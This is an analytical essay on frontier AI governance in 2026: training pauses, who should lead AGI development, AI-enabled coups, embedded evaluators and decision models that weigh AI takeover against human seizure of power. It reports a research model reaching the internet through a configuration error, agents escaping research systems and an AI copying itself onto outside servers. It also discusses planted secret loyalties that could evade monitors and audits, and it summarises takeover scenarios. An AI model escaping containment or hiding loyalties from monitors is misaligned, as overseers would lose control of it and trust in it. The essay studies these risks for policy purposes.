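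In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and got out, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI resumed training after 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found several vulnerabilities in an earlier review. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

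Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January to work on safety and security. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

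The delay lasted at least six weeks, nearly as long as the seven weeks a leading model typically stays at the top of Epoch's index. Anthropic therefore accepted a real competitive disadvantage without having a large lead. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Races to the bottom and to the top

Amodei has long argued that companies can also race to the top, meaning one company's good safety practices push its rivals to adopt them. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he said Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. He also said the company published some of its safety work so others could use it.

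Events in autumn 2026 give this idea some support. On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But both companies had just had serious incidents, so they may have been reacting to the same danger rather than copying each other. Endorsing a slower pace is also much easier than slowing down. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

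In a letter, employees had already asked the industry to coordinate and prepare for slowing frontier development if that became necessary. The Hugging Face attack then made many people far more alarmed, according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that by early December, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. If people inside rival companies want the same slowdown and still don't get it, competition is probably part of the reason.

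The clearest sign of that pressure is that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, while Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Some of the difference may be because the 14-day rule is an experiment, but a company that waited three months alone could lose its place at the frontier. Competition seems to lead companies to copy one another's statements and easier precautions, but to cut back on more burdensome ones when rivals are close.

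Companies might not be able to fix this by agreeing among themselves. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the same article, notes that a joint slowdown could count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. Eleven weeks after the September statements, the US had passed no new law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones can't. If he is right, a race to the top that ends in legislation could leave fewer companies at the frontier.

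Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Scher estimates that the US would lose its lead in about six months even if every American company stopped with Anthropic. Six-week delays could help a good deal if each new model needs a few more weeks of safety work. If alignment needs another decade, companies and their rivals would have to stop for about 90 times as long.

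## Who is assumed to lead, and whether they can be trusted

Anthropic spent six weeks on safety because its leaders chose to. Another company in the same position could have used those weeks to pull further ahead. How much a lead protects people therefore depends on who holds it. "Concentration" only describes how few leaders there are, so each analysis has to assume who they would be.

| Analysis | Assumed leader | Checks on the leader | Misconduct weighed against AI takeover |
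|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *What is a Singleton?* | Any top-level agency, from a world republic to a machine | Depends on the kind of singleton | Fears a bad singleton however it forms |
| Aschenbrenner | The US government, with allies | The constitution and a chain of command | Thinks alignment is solvable and stresses the danger of a dictatorship winning |
| MacAskill | Nine democracies | Weighted votes, divided model weights, shutdown switches | Wants time for alignment without a single ruler |
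| Bostrom, *Open Global Investment* | One or more companies | Safety rules and shareholders worldwide | Would consider a single company if the takeover risk is serious |
| Scher and colleagues | The US and China, jointly enforcing a halt | Each can veto the other | Accept possible abuse in order to avoid extinction |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | A committee of executives and officials | Members read one another's AI logs | Prefer slowing down to extinction, but don't recommend this path |
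| Forethought, on a merger | A western project close to the US government | Rules that a powerful project might ignore | Guesses that concentrated power outweighs the safety gains |

An argument for one of these leaders rarely applies to another. MacAskill's shutdown switches, for example, would protect nobody if one government held them all.

Forethought's note on world government compares who might lead the first AGI project if that project becomes a de facto world government. It rates a company the worst choice. If the company's AI obeys the chief executive, the chief executive becomes an autocrat. If the AI obeys the company's rules, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders would run the world. The note rates a government better, and several democracies better still, because the others can resist if one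 turns authoritarian.

The note doesn't favour including every country. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by only about 80. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. Support was lower, but still 31%, in the countries most likely to join such a project. The number of people represented also matters only if the project keeps obeying their governments once it has superintelligence.

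### How a few people could seize power

Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed very few people, as when ten soldiers took power in Ghana in 1981, but they could succeed only if the rest of the armed forces stood aside. Coups are rare in mature democracies largely because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, describes three ways that advanced AI could remove this protection. All three assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking.

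A head of state could use AI to replace people who might refuse an order. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and their developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, some robots will follow illegal orders. This danger depends less on the number of AI projects than on who designs the chain of command, since a head of state could demand obedient robots from five suppliers as easily as from one. Competition might help the head of state, who could buy from whichever company attached the fewest conditions.

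The second is to hide a loyalty inside an AI system. An executive whose AI systems do all the research could order them to build a successor that secretly serves the executive. That successor could pass the loyalty on to later systems, including ones that the army eventually buys. The number of projects matters a great deal here, because rivals with similar abilities could examine one another's systems and watch them in use. If one project is far ahead, nobody else has the expertise to audit it, and its own audit would be unreliable because the AI systems doing it might share the loyalty.

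The third is exclusive access to the best systems. A small group could use them to plan political strategy, hack into military robots or design weapons in secret. The risk depends on the gap between projects as well as their number, since four companies that are years behind can't check a fifth. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within four months of AI fully automating AI research. Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Competition encourages companies to share access, but each could still reserve its best systems for a few executives.

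Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent projects. How much this helps depends on how many compromised units a coup needs. Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of an army's robots, and each has an independent 5% chance of having planted a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one has done so is 14%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. The chance that at least two have is 0.7%. Three suppliers are therefore safer than one if the other robots would fight the compromised ones, and more dangerous if a third of the army could seize the capital before anyone reacted. Having three suppliers also gives no protection if all three used the same company's AI to design their robots.

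### Skill without good intentions, and the reverse

A leader needs both competence at alignment, which is the ability to build AI that does what its makers intend, and the good intentions to use that AI without seizing power or harming others. Arguments about trust often merge these traits, but a leader can have only one of them. A careful, well-funded tyrant might be competent at alignment but have bad intentions, while a democratic government that rushes its project might mean well but lack that competence.

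The numbers below are invented to illustrate how this could change a verdict. Each cell gives the chance of a good outcome, which is the chance that alignment succeeds times the chance that nobody then abuses the AI, rounded to a whole number.

| Who builds it | Alignment is easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled but ruthless leader | 95% × 30% = 29% | 90% × 30% = 27% | 60% × 30% = 18% |
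| Well-meaning but unskilled leader | 95% × 90% = 86% | 30% × 90% = 27% | 5% × 90% = 5% |
| Several projects | 95% × 90% = 86% | 50% × 90% = 45% | 10% × 90% = 9% |

If alignment is easy, the outcome depends almost entirely on intentions, and a single well-meaning leader is no better than several projects. If it is hard, the ruthless leader offers the best odds, because nobody else is likely to build an AI that obeys anyone. In the middle column, each leader has a 27% chance of avoiding both AI takeover and tyranny. The ruthless one brings a 10% risk of takeover and a 63% risk of tyranny, while the well-meaning one brings risks of 70% and 3%. Someone who thinks a dictatorship is much less bad than extinction would choose the ruthless leader.

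Outside checks can make up for bad intentions more easily than for a lack of skill. If checks raised the ruthless leader's chance of behaving acceptably from 30% to 60%, the middle column would become 90% × 60%, or 54%, which is higher than the figure for several projects. Supervision would not do the same for the unskilled leader, whose chance of a good outcome can't exceed 30% until somebody improves the alignment work.

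The two traits also affect each other. A leader who plans to seize power has a reason to keep out auditors, who might also have found signs of misalignment. Anyone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust it with weapons and can't easily have other people watch it. Forethought notes that such a coup might succeed only until the AI took power for itself. Abuse by people and takeover by AI can therefore both happen, so the table makes the ruthless leader look somewhat better than it should.

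### The danger of one dominant project

One critic of a single dominant project compares it to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who want to use it for good. The critic argues that people and organisations behave decently partly because others reward and punish them, and that a project able to overpower everybody would escape that pressure. Its staff might keep bad news from its leaders, and it would attract people who want power. Even if it behaved well, everyone else would depend on its goodwill. Three comparable projects would face some pressure to behave well, since they would compete for customers and could punish one another's misconduct, though they might also collude.

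The best reply is that spreading the technology also gives it to worse people. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* warns that one vicious owner of an obedient AGI could be enough to cause disaster. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* goes further and suggests that the greatest possible concentration may be safest. It argues that much of the danger from powerful people comes from competition for power, which selects for ruthlessness and corrupts the winners, and that a person with nothing left to fear would usually become better over time.

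Nobody can test that claim against history, because every dictator has had rivals to fear. If it is wrong, the mistake might be permanent. The point about vicious owners is stronger, particularly if attackers have the advantage, but it better supports keeping the most destructive abilities in few hands than having one ruler. Forethought would treat each ability separately. Several government bodies would oversee military research, people who secure critical systems would get hacking tools first, and almost everyone would get help with strategy. As with Drexler's services, separate rules are harder to apply when one general model has all these abilities.

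Barak worries about concentrated power at home, but he writes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that a world dominated by China under its current regime would not be free. He wants democracies to keep their advantage by building more computing power, energy and industry, which doesn't require them to put one domestic project in charge.

### What outsiders could check in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to publish its confidential framework for reviewing these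 models. Government review helps to check companies, but it is hard for anyone outside government to oversee that review when the process is confidential.

Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". A summary by a law firm, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes a single page with four layers of oversight:

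1. The company monitors its models during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government doesn't appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These layers mostly concern what models do, such as hacking into systems or helping with biological weapons. They are much better suited to checking a company's competence than its intentions, because an executive who misused an obedient model might not trigger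 any of them.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, can see more. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the hidden material. The evaluators still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

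Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November, but said they fell short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. According to NDTV, both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets.

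The companies also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

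### Making a leader checkable

Outsiders can check whether a leader has the means to act on bad intentions, even though they can't inspect the intentions directly. They would need to know who can command the most capable models and what those people have asked for. A project could log every request, have reviewers outside the leader's control read the logs, and require several people to approve access to models without safeguards. Forethought also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places. Comparing the fingerprints later would show whether someone had altered the model, but not whether someone had planted a hidden loyalty in it during training.

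Finding a planted loyalty takes deeper access. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), which Forethought cites, teams searched a model for an objective that its developers had hidden. Every team that could examine the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. An auditor would therefore need the training data, and ideally the training code and records of who changed it. Companies are most reluctant to share such information.

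AI systems could do some of the monitoring, and Barak trusts them more in that role than he trusts their character to prevent a power grab. An AI monitor can read more documents than any human inspector, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so governments could let it see more secrets. But he doesn't want an AI to leak classified information on its own judgement, partly because a system in a sealed facility may not know enough to recognise a coup. Forethought, however, wants AI systems to alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. The two positions are compatible if the law specifies in advance who receives the alert, such as a court or a legislative committee with security clearance.

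If only one project can build an AI good enough to monitor its own systems, a hidden loyalty could affect both the monitor and the systems, and giving outsiders a copy of the monitor would not help. A second project with comparable abilities would make the monitoring far more credible. A single project could still let outsiders observe its training from the start, but the government running it would have to accept inspectors it didn't choose. Congress would have more power to insist on this before a merger than after one, when the project might already have the only AI capable of finding out what its leaders were doing.

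## Models that state their parameters

An adviser who wants a single national AI project and one who wants five companies may disagree about only one parameter, but readers often have to infer the value each has assumed. Several researchers have built models in which they state these values.

### Three strategies on one chart

In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) sort most plans for governing AI into three strategies, which differ in how many projects they leave at the frontier:

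- Cooperative Development keeps several projects. Governments regulate them, and careful developers use their lead to build defences before dangerous AI spreads. Its supporters include Buterin and Christiano.
- Strategic Advantage has one. The US, perhaps with close allies, more or less nationalises its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first, as Aschenbrenner proposes.
- Global Moratorium has none above a certain level of capability until alignment research and institutions catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports it.

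Katzke also co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues against an American race, but here he and his colleagues treat such a race as the best choice under some conditions.

The chart has two axes. One is alignment difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, the methods developers already use are enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers need methods that are still experimental, such as tools for reading a model's internal activity. From level 8 upwards, they need fundamentally new approaches, or cannot align the AI at all. The other axis is the number of years until transformative AI, meaning AI that can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Combined with the discussion around it, the chart gives roughly these preferences:

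| Alignment | About 3 years or less | Under 5 years | 5–20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Possibly a moratorium | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Possibly a moratorium | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger oversight, or Strategic Advantage at levels 5–6 | Cooperative Development |
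| Very hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

If alignment is easy and transformative AI is 25 years away, Martin and colleagues prefer Cooperative Development because it concentrates power the least and lets governments change course later. If alignment is easy but transformative AI is four years away, defences may not spread through society in time, so they prefer one project that keeps dangerous abilities away from malicious people. If alignment difficulty is at level 9 and transformative AI is four years away, nobody can control the result, so it doesn't matter who wins. They call this a "suicide race" and prefer a moratorium.

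At level 9 with 25 years to go, the recommendation is again Cooperative Development. Researchers might find a safer kind of AI in that time, and campaigning for a moratorium now could waste political support that people will need later.

This leaves out the strategies' own effect on the timeline. A national race shortens the timeline, and a moratorium lengthens it. A successful moratorium could therefore move the world from the left of the table to the right, where several regulated projects look best. *A Narrow Path*, which proposes a 20-year moratorium, plans for something like this, since development would eventually resume.

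A person's position on the chart can also change as time passes, even if their views stay the same. Somebody who expected transformative AI at the end of 2030 had six years left when Martin and colleagues published their analysis in December 2024, which put them in the third column. By December 2026 they had four years left. If they think alignment is moderately hard, the recommendation has changed from several closely supervised projects to a national race or a moratorium.

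### What the chart assumes

Martin and colleagues are inconsistent about the conditions that favour Strategic Advantage. In their summary, they recommend it when alignment is easy and timelines are short. In their note on the chart, they write that on fairly short timelines it becomes more favourable as alignment gets harder. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that harder alignment weakens the case for a national project.

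The longer discussion gives two reasons for a national project, which explains most of the difference. When alignment is easy, the project is useful because it prevents misuse, and this matters most when there is little time to prepare. At moderate difficulty (levels 5 and 6), regulators may be unable to make several companies do enough alignment work, whereas a central project can do as much as it wants. This second reason still applies on longer timelines. But Martin and colleagues also warn that a race puts the project under pressure to cut safety work, especially when alignment is hard. Moderate difficulty therefore favours a national project only if its leaders resist that pressure.

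The chart also assumes that the reader has no initial preference among the strategies. Martin and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but make it to isolate the effects of difficulty and time. A reader who expects a national race to start a war should object to the race a little less as timelines shorten, but may still reject it in every cell of the chart.

They also assume that all three strategies are feasible, that China might negotiate in good faith, and that the wrong people won't always take over a military AI project. They think Cooperative Development is the easiest to enact and a moratorium the hardest, but the chart leaves this out. The main question for Kokotajlo and his colleagues is whether an agreement is feasible, so the chart can't settle their disagreement with Aschenbrenner.

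Martin and colleagues don't give takeoff speed and the offence-defence balance their own axes because they expect both to change with timelines and alignment difficulty. They think that longer timelines usually mean a slower takeoff, and that harder alignment favours attackers because it makes reliable defensive AI harder to build. Short timelines also favour attackers, since one attacker can use a new technology immediately while a whole society has to adopt the defence.

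These links are plausible, but they miss some important cases. Alignment could be easy while engineered diseases remain much easier to make than to stop. The chart would put that world in the top row, but the fear of attackers would favour a national project or a moratorium even on a fairly long timeline. Researchers might also need 25 years to find a missing idea and then reach superintelligence within weeks, helped by the chips companies had built in the meantime. That world belongs in the last column, but people would have very little time to cooperate once takeoff began.

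### A modest chance that alignment is hard

Each cell shows what to do if the difficulty of alignment and the timeline are known, but governments have to choose without knowing either. One reader objected that even a modest chance that alignment is hard favours a moratorium, because a misaligned superintelligence would be so much worse than a delay.

Some invented numbers support the objection. Suppose that there is an 80% chance that alignment is manageable, in which case a national race has a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a 20% chance that it is very hard, in which case the risk is 95%. The total risk from racing is

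0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 95% = 27%.

If a moratorium carries a 15% risk whether or not alignment is very hard, because it might collapse, it is much safer overall than racing, even though racing would be safer in the more likely case that alignment is not very hard. Racing has the lower total risk only if the chance of very hard alignment is below about 6%.

A co-author replied that the preferences shown in the chart apply only when the difficulty and timeline are certain, and agreed that allowing for uncertainty would probably favour a moratorium more. But he warned that a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome if alignment is feasible. It might slow the most careful developers while somebody else builds a misaligned system, leaving nobody with the AI needed to defend against it. In the example, racing becomes better again if the risk under a moratorium rises from 15% to 30%, so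 the dispute is mostly about whether a moratorium would hold.

Being able to change course is also valuable under uncertainty. Martin and colleagues think governments could move from Cooperative Development to either of the other strategies, but would struggle to leave a race once it had destroyed the trust needed for an agreement. They therefore suggest cooperation as the default when nobody knows which cell the world is in. This advice is less useful if advanced AI arrives soon, because governments might not learn that alignment is hard until it is too late to switch.

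### Scenarios sorted by speed and concentration

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, started with 25 parameters and kept the nine that seemed most important and independent. They include whether AI can greatly speed up AI research, whether one developer is at least a year ahead and whether anyone can download powerful models. Each has a yes-or-no answer, which gives 512 possible combinations. The researchers discarded combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into scenarios, which they revised after consulting experts.

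In the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five scenarios with two endings each. They place the scenarios on a grid of speed against concentration, though they say the positions are only approximate. The endings suggest that these two variables don't determine whether things go well. In the slowest scenario, AI becomes a cheap, widely shared tool if one company's last enormous training run disappoints. If the run succeeds, another company releases a similar model for anyone to download, other people remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

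In another scenario, a few American companies dominate AI. Europe copes reasonably well if it has a competitive developer of its own, but otherwise has little defence when those companies threaten to withdraw their services. In a third scenario, governments cooperate after an AI copies itself onto outside servers. The better outcome depends on researchers learning to detect deception in AI systems.

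The researchers gave none of the scenarios a probability. They left out worlds where powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse because they considered misuse more relevant to policy, though they didn't think such worlds were unlikely. Counting the endings is therefore a misleading way to judge whether diffusion is dangerous.

They also ruled out the combination of a clear front-runner and an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there was an international agreement. By their definitions, this combination includes a Chinese project a year ahead of everyone else, which is the outcome Aschenbrenner most wants to prevent.

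### Sorting the disasters

Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, classify seven accounts of how AI might take over, including three by Christiano and two by Critch. They classify them by whether AI improves suddenly or gradually, whether one system takes over or many, and how the systems came to have the wrong goals. The accounts cover all four combinations of speed and number. In one of Critch's stories, for example, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide up the Earth and the space above it to avoid fighting. In Kokotajlo's 2019 account, a single power comes to dominate after gradual progress.

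A gradual takeoff with many AI systems therefore doesn't rule out a takeover. But the classification includes only stories that end in takeover, so it can't show which arrangement is safer. The list may also be far from complete. In a survey, AI safety and governance researchers thought that three of the best-known stories covered only about half of the existential catastrophes that AI might cause.

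The classification shows a useful link between alignment and competition. If AI systems' goals are very far from what people want, serious accidents should happen early, and only intense competition would explain why companies kept using the systems. If the goals are nearly right, there are fewer warnings, and much weaker competition could lead to disaster.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), to which Clarke and Martin contributed, mapped links of this kind. It built on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of disagreements about alignment. In MTAIR's map, beliefs about how people will build human-level AI affect beliefs about takeoff speed, which affect beliefs about whether one project could gain a decisive advantage. A reader who changes an early belief can trace the effects on later ones.

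The map is more realistic than a chart with two axes, but it is harder to fill in. A yes-or-no question that depends on three other yes-or-no questions needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of answers. MTAIR's published work is mainly about how the questions connect, and much less about what the probabilities should be.

### Sorting by which countries gain

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how eight possible futures could affect world power. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes three of them. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development leaves the US ahead of everyone else. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development.

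This comparison helps a government see who would gain from concentration. It doesn't show which future is safest, because a country could gain enormous power from AI and then lose control of it. An American official who likes "The New '90s" and a safety researcher who fears it may agree about everything that happens before AI becomes dangerous.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer to connecting the two concerns. It models the race as a series of games between states and adds risks such as misuse and misalignment, which could give the states a reason to cooperate. These risks can change the result even if each year of racing looks fairly safe. An independent 3% chance of disaster each year becomes a chance of about 26% over ten years. The older race model in *Racing to the Precipice* also includes the risk of disaster, but treats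 the race as a single contest.

### How bad is a seizure of power?

None of these models gives a direct way to trade a lower risk of AI takeover against a higher risk that people use AI to seize power. A simple calculation can do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risks are:

| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 15% |
| Seizure of power by people | 20% | 8% |

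Let w be how bad a seizure of power is compared with an AI takeover, where 1 means equally bad and 0.5 means half as bad. If the two outcomes can't both happen, the expected harm is 10 + 20w with one project and 15 + 8w with several. One project is better if

10 + 20w < 15 + 8w,

which means that w must be below 5/12, or about 0.42. In general, the break-even value is

w = (extra takeover risk with several projects) / (extra seizure risk with one project).

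Two people could agree on all four probabilities and still reach opposite verdicts. Someone who thinks a dictatorship is a quarter as bad as a takeover would choose one project, and someone who thinks it is half as bad would choose several. Better forecasts of AI would not resolve their disagreement, because it would be about values.

Martin and colleagues' ranking of outcomes shows why people might choose different values of w. They put human extinction in the same category as permanent regimes under which suffering outweighs everything good, and rank a stable surveillance state where most lives are still worth living as less bad. A seizure of power could lead to either kind of regime, so w should depend on who is likely to seize power and what they would do with it.

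The result can change if only one estimate changes:

| Change to the example | Break-even value of w |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| Takeover risk with several projects is 25% | 1.25 |
| Takeover risk with one project is 15% | 0 |
| Seizure risk with one project is 12% | 1.25 |

If competition makes safety work much worse, as in the second row, one project is better even for someone who thinks a dictatorship is as bad as an AI takeover. If a merger provokes China into racing harder, as Forethought fears, one project may be no safer from takeover than several. The break-even value is then zero, so several projects are better for anyone who cares at all about seizures of power. In the last row, outside checks make a seizure of power less likely, and one project becomes attractive again.

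### When the inputs move together

Changing one number at a time can mislead because the risks affect one another. People who want to seize power with AI need systems that obey them, so hard alignment makes AI takeover more likely but a successful human seizure of power less likely. Suppose that if alignment is easy, the takeover risk is 2% with one project and 3% with several, while the seizure risk is 25% with one and 10% with several. The break-even value of w is then 1/15, or about 0.07. If alignment is hard, suppose the takeover risks are 40% and 60% and the seizure risks are 10% and 4%. The break-even value is then 20/6, or about 3.3.

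Nearly everyone would choose several projects in the first case and, as long as the single project was careful, one in the second.

The inputs are also rough guesses. In the original example, the extra takeover risk with several projects was five percentage points. If it ranges from zero to ten points, the break-even value ranges from 0 to 0.83. That range includes many reasonable views about how bad a dictatorship is, so the calculation can't be used to choose between them. It can still show which estimate would be most useful to improve.

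Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the same people contributed to several of them. Martin worked on the strategy chart, the classification of takeover stories and MTAIR's map. Kokotajlo and Davidson were among the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations. These people may all be right, but they could also share a mistake that none of the models would reveal.

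### Options the model leaves out

A model can only recommend an option it includes. The strategy chart has no cell for Hendrycks's plan, in which states deter one another by threatening sabotage. *AI 2040* also fits awkwardly between the chart's categories, because it keeps several companies at the frontier but has two governments limit their pace.

Adding an option can matter more than improving the estimates for the existing ones. Suppose an enforced slowdown with several projects has a takeover risk of 8% and a seizure risk of 10%. Its expected harm is 8 + 10w, which is lower than one project's for any w. It also does better than several unrestrained projects unless a seizure of power is more than 3.5 times as bad as a takeover. The two people who disagreed about whether to have one project or several would probably both choose the slowdown.

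They would still have to ask whether they could get it. If a failed attempt did no harm, it would be worth trying even at the low odds that the AI Futures Project gives its own plan. But if a government gave up its lead while negotiating and its rival then raced ahead, both people could face a worse choice than the one they started with.
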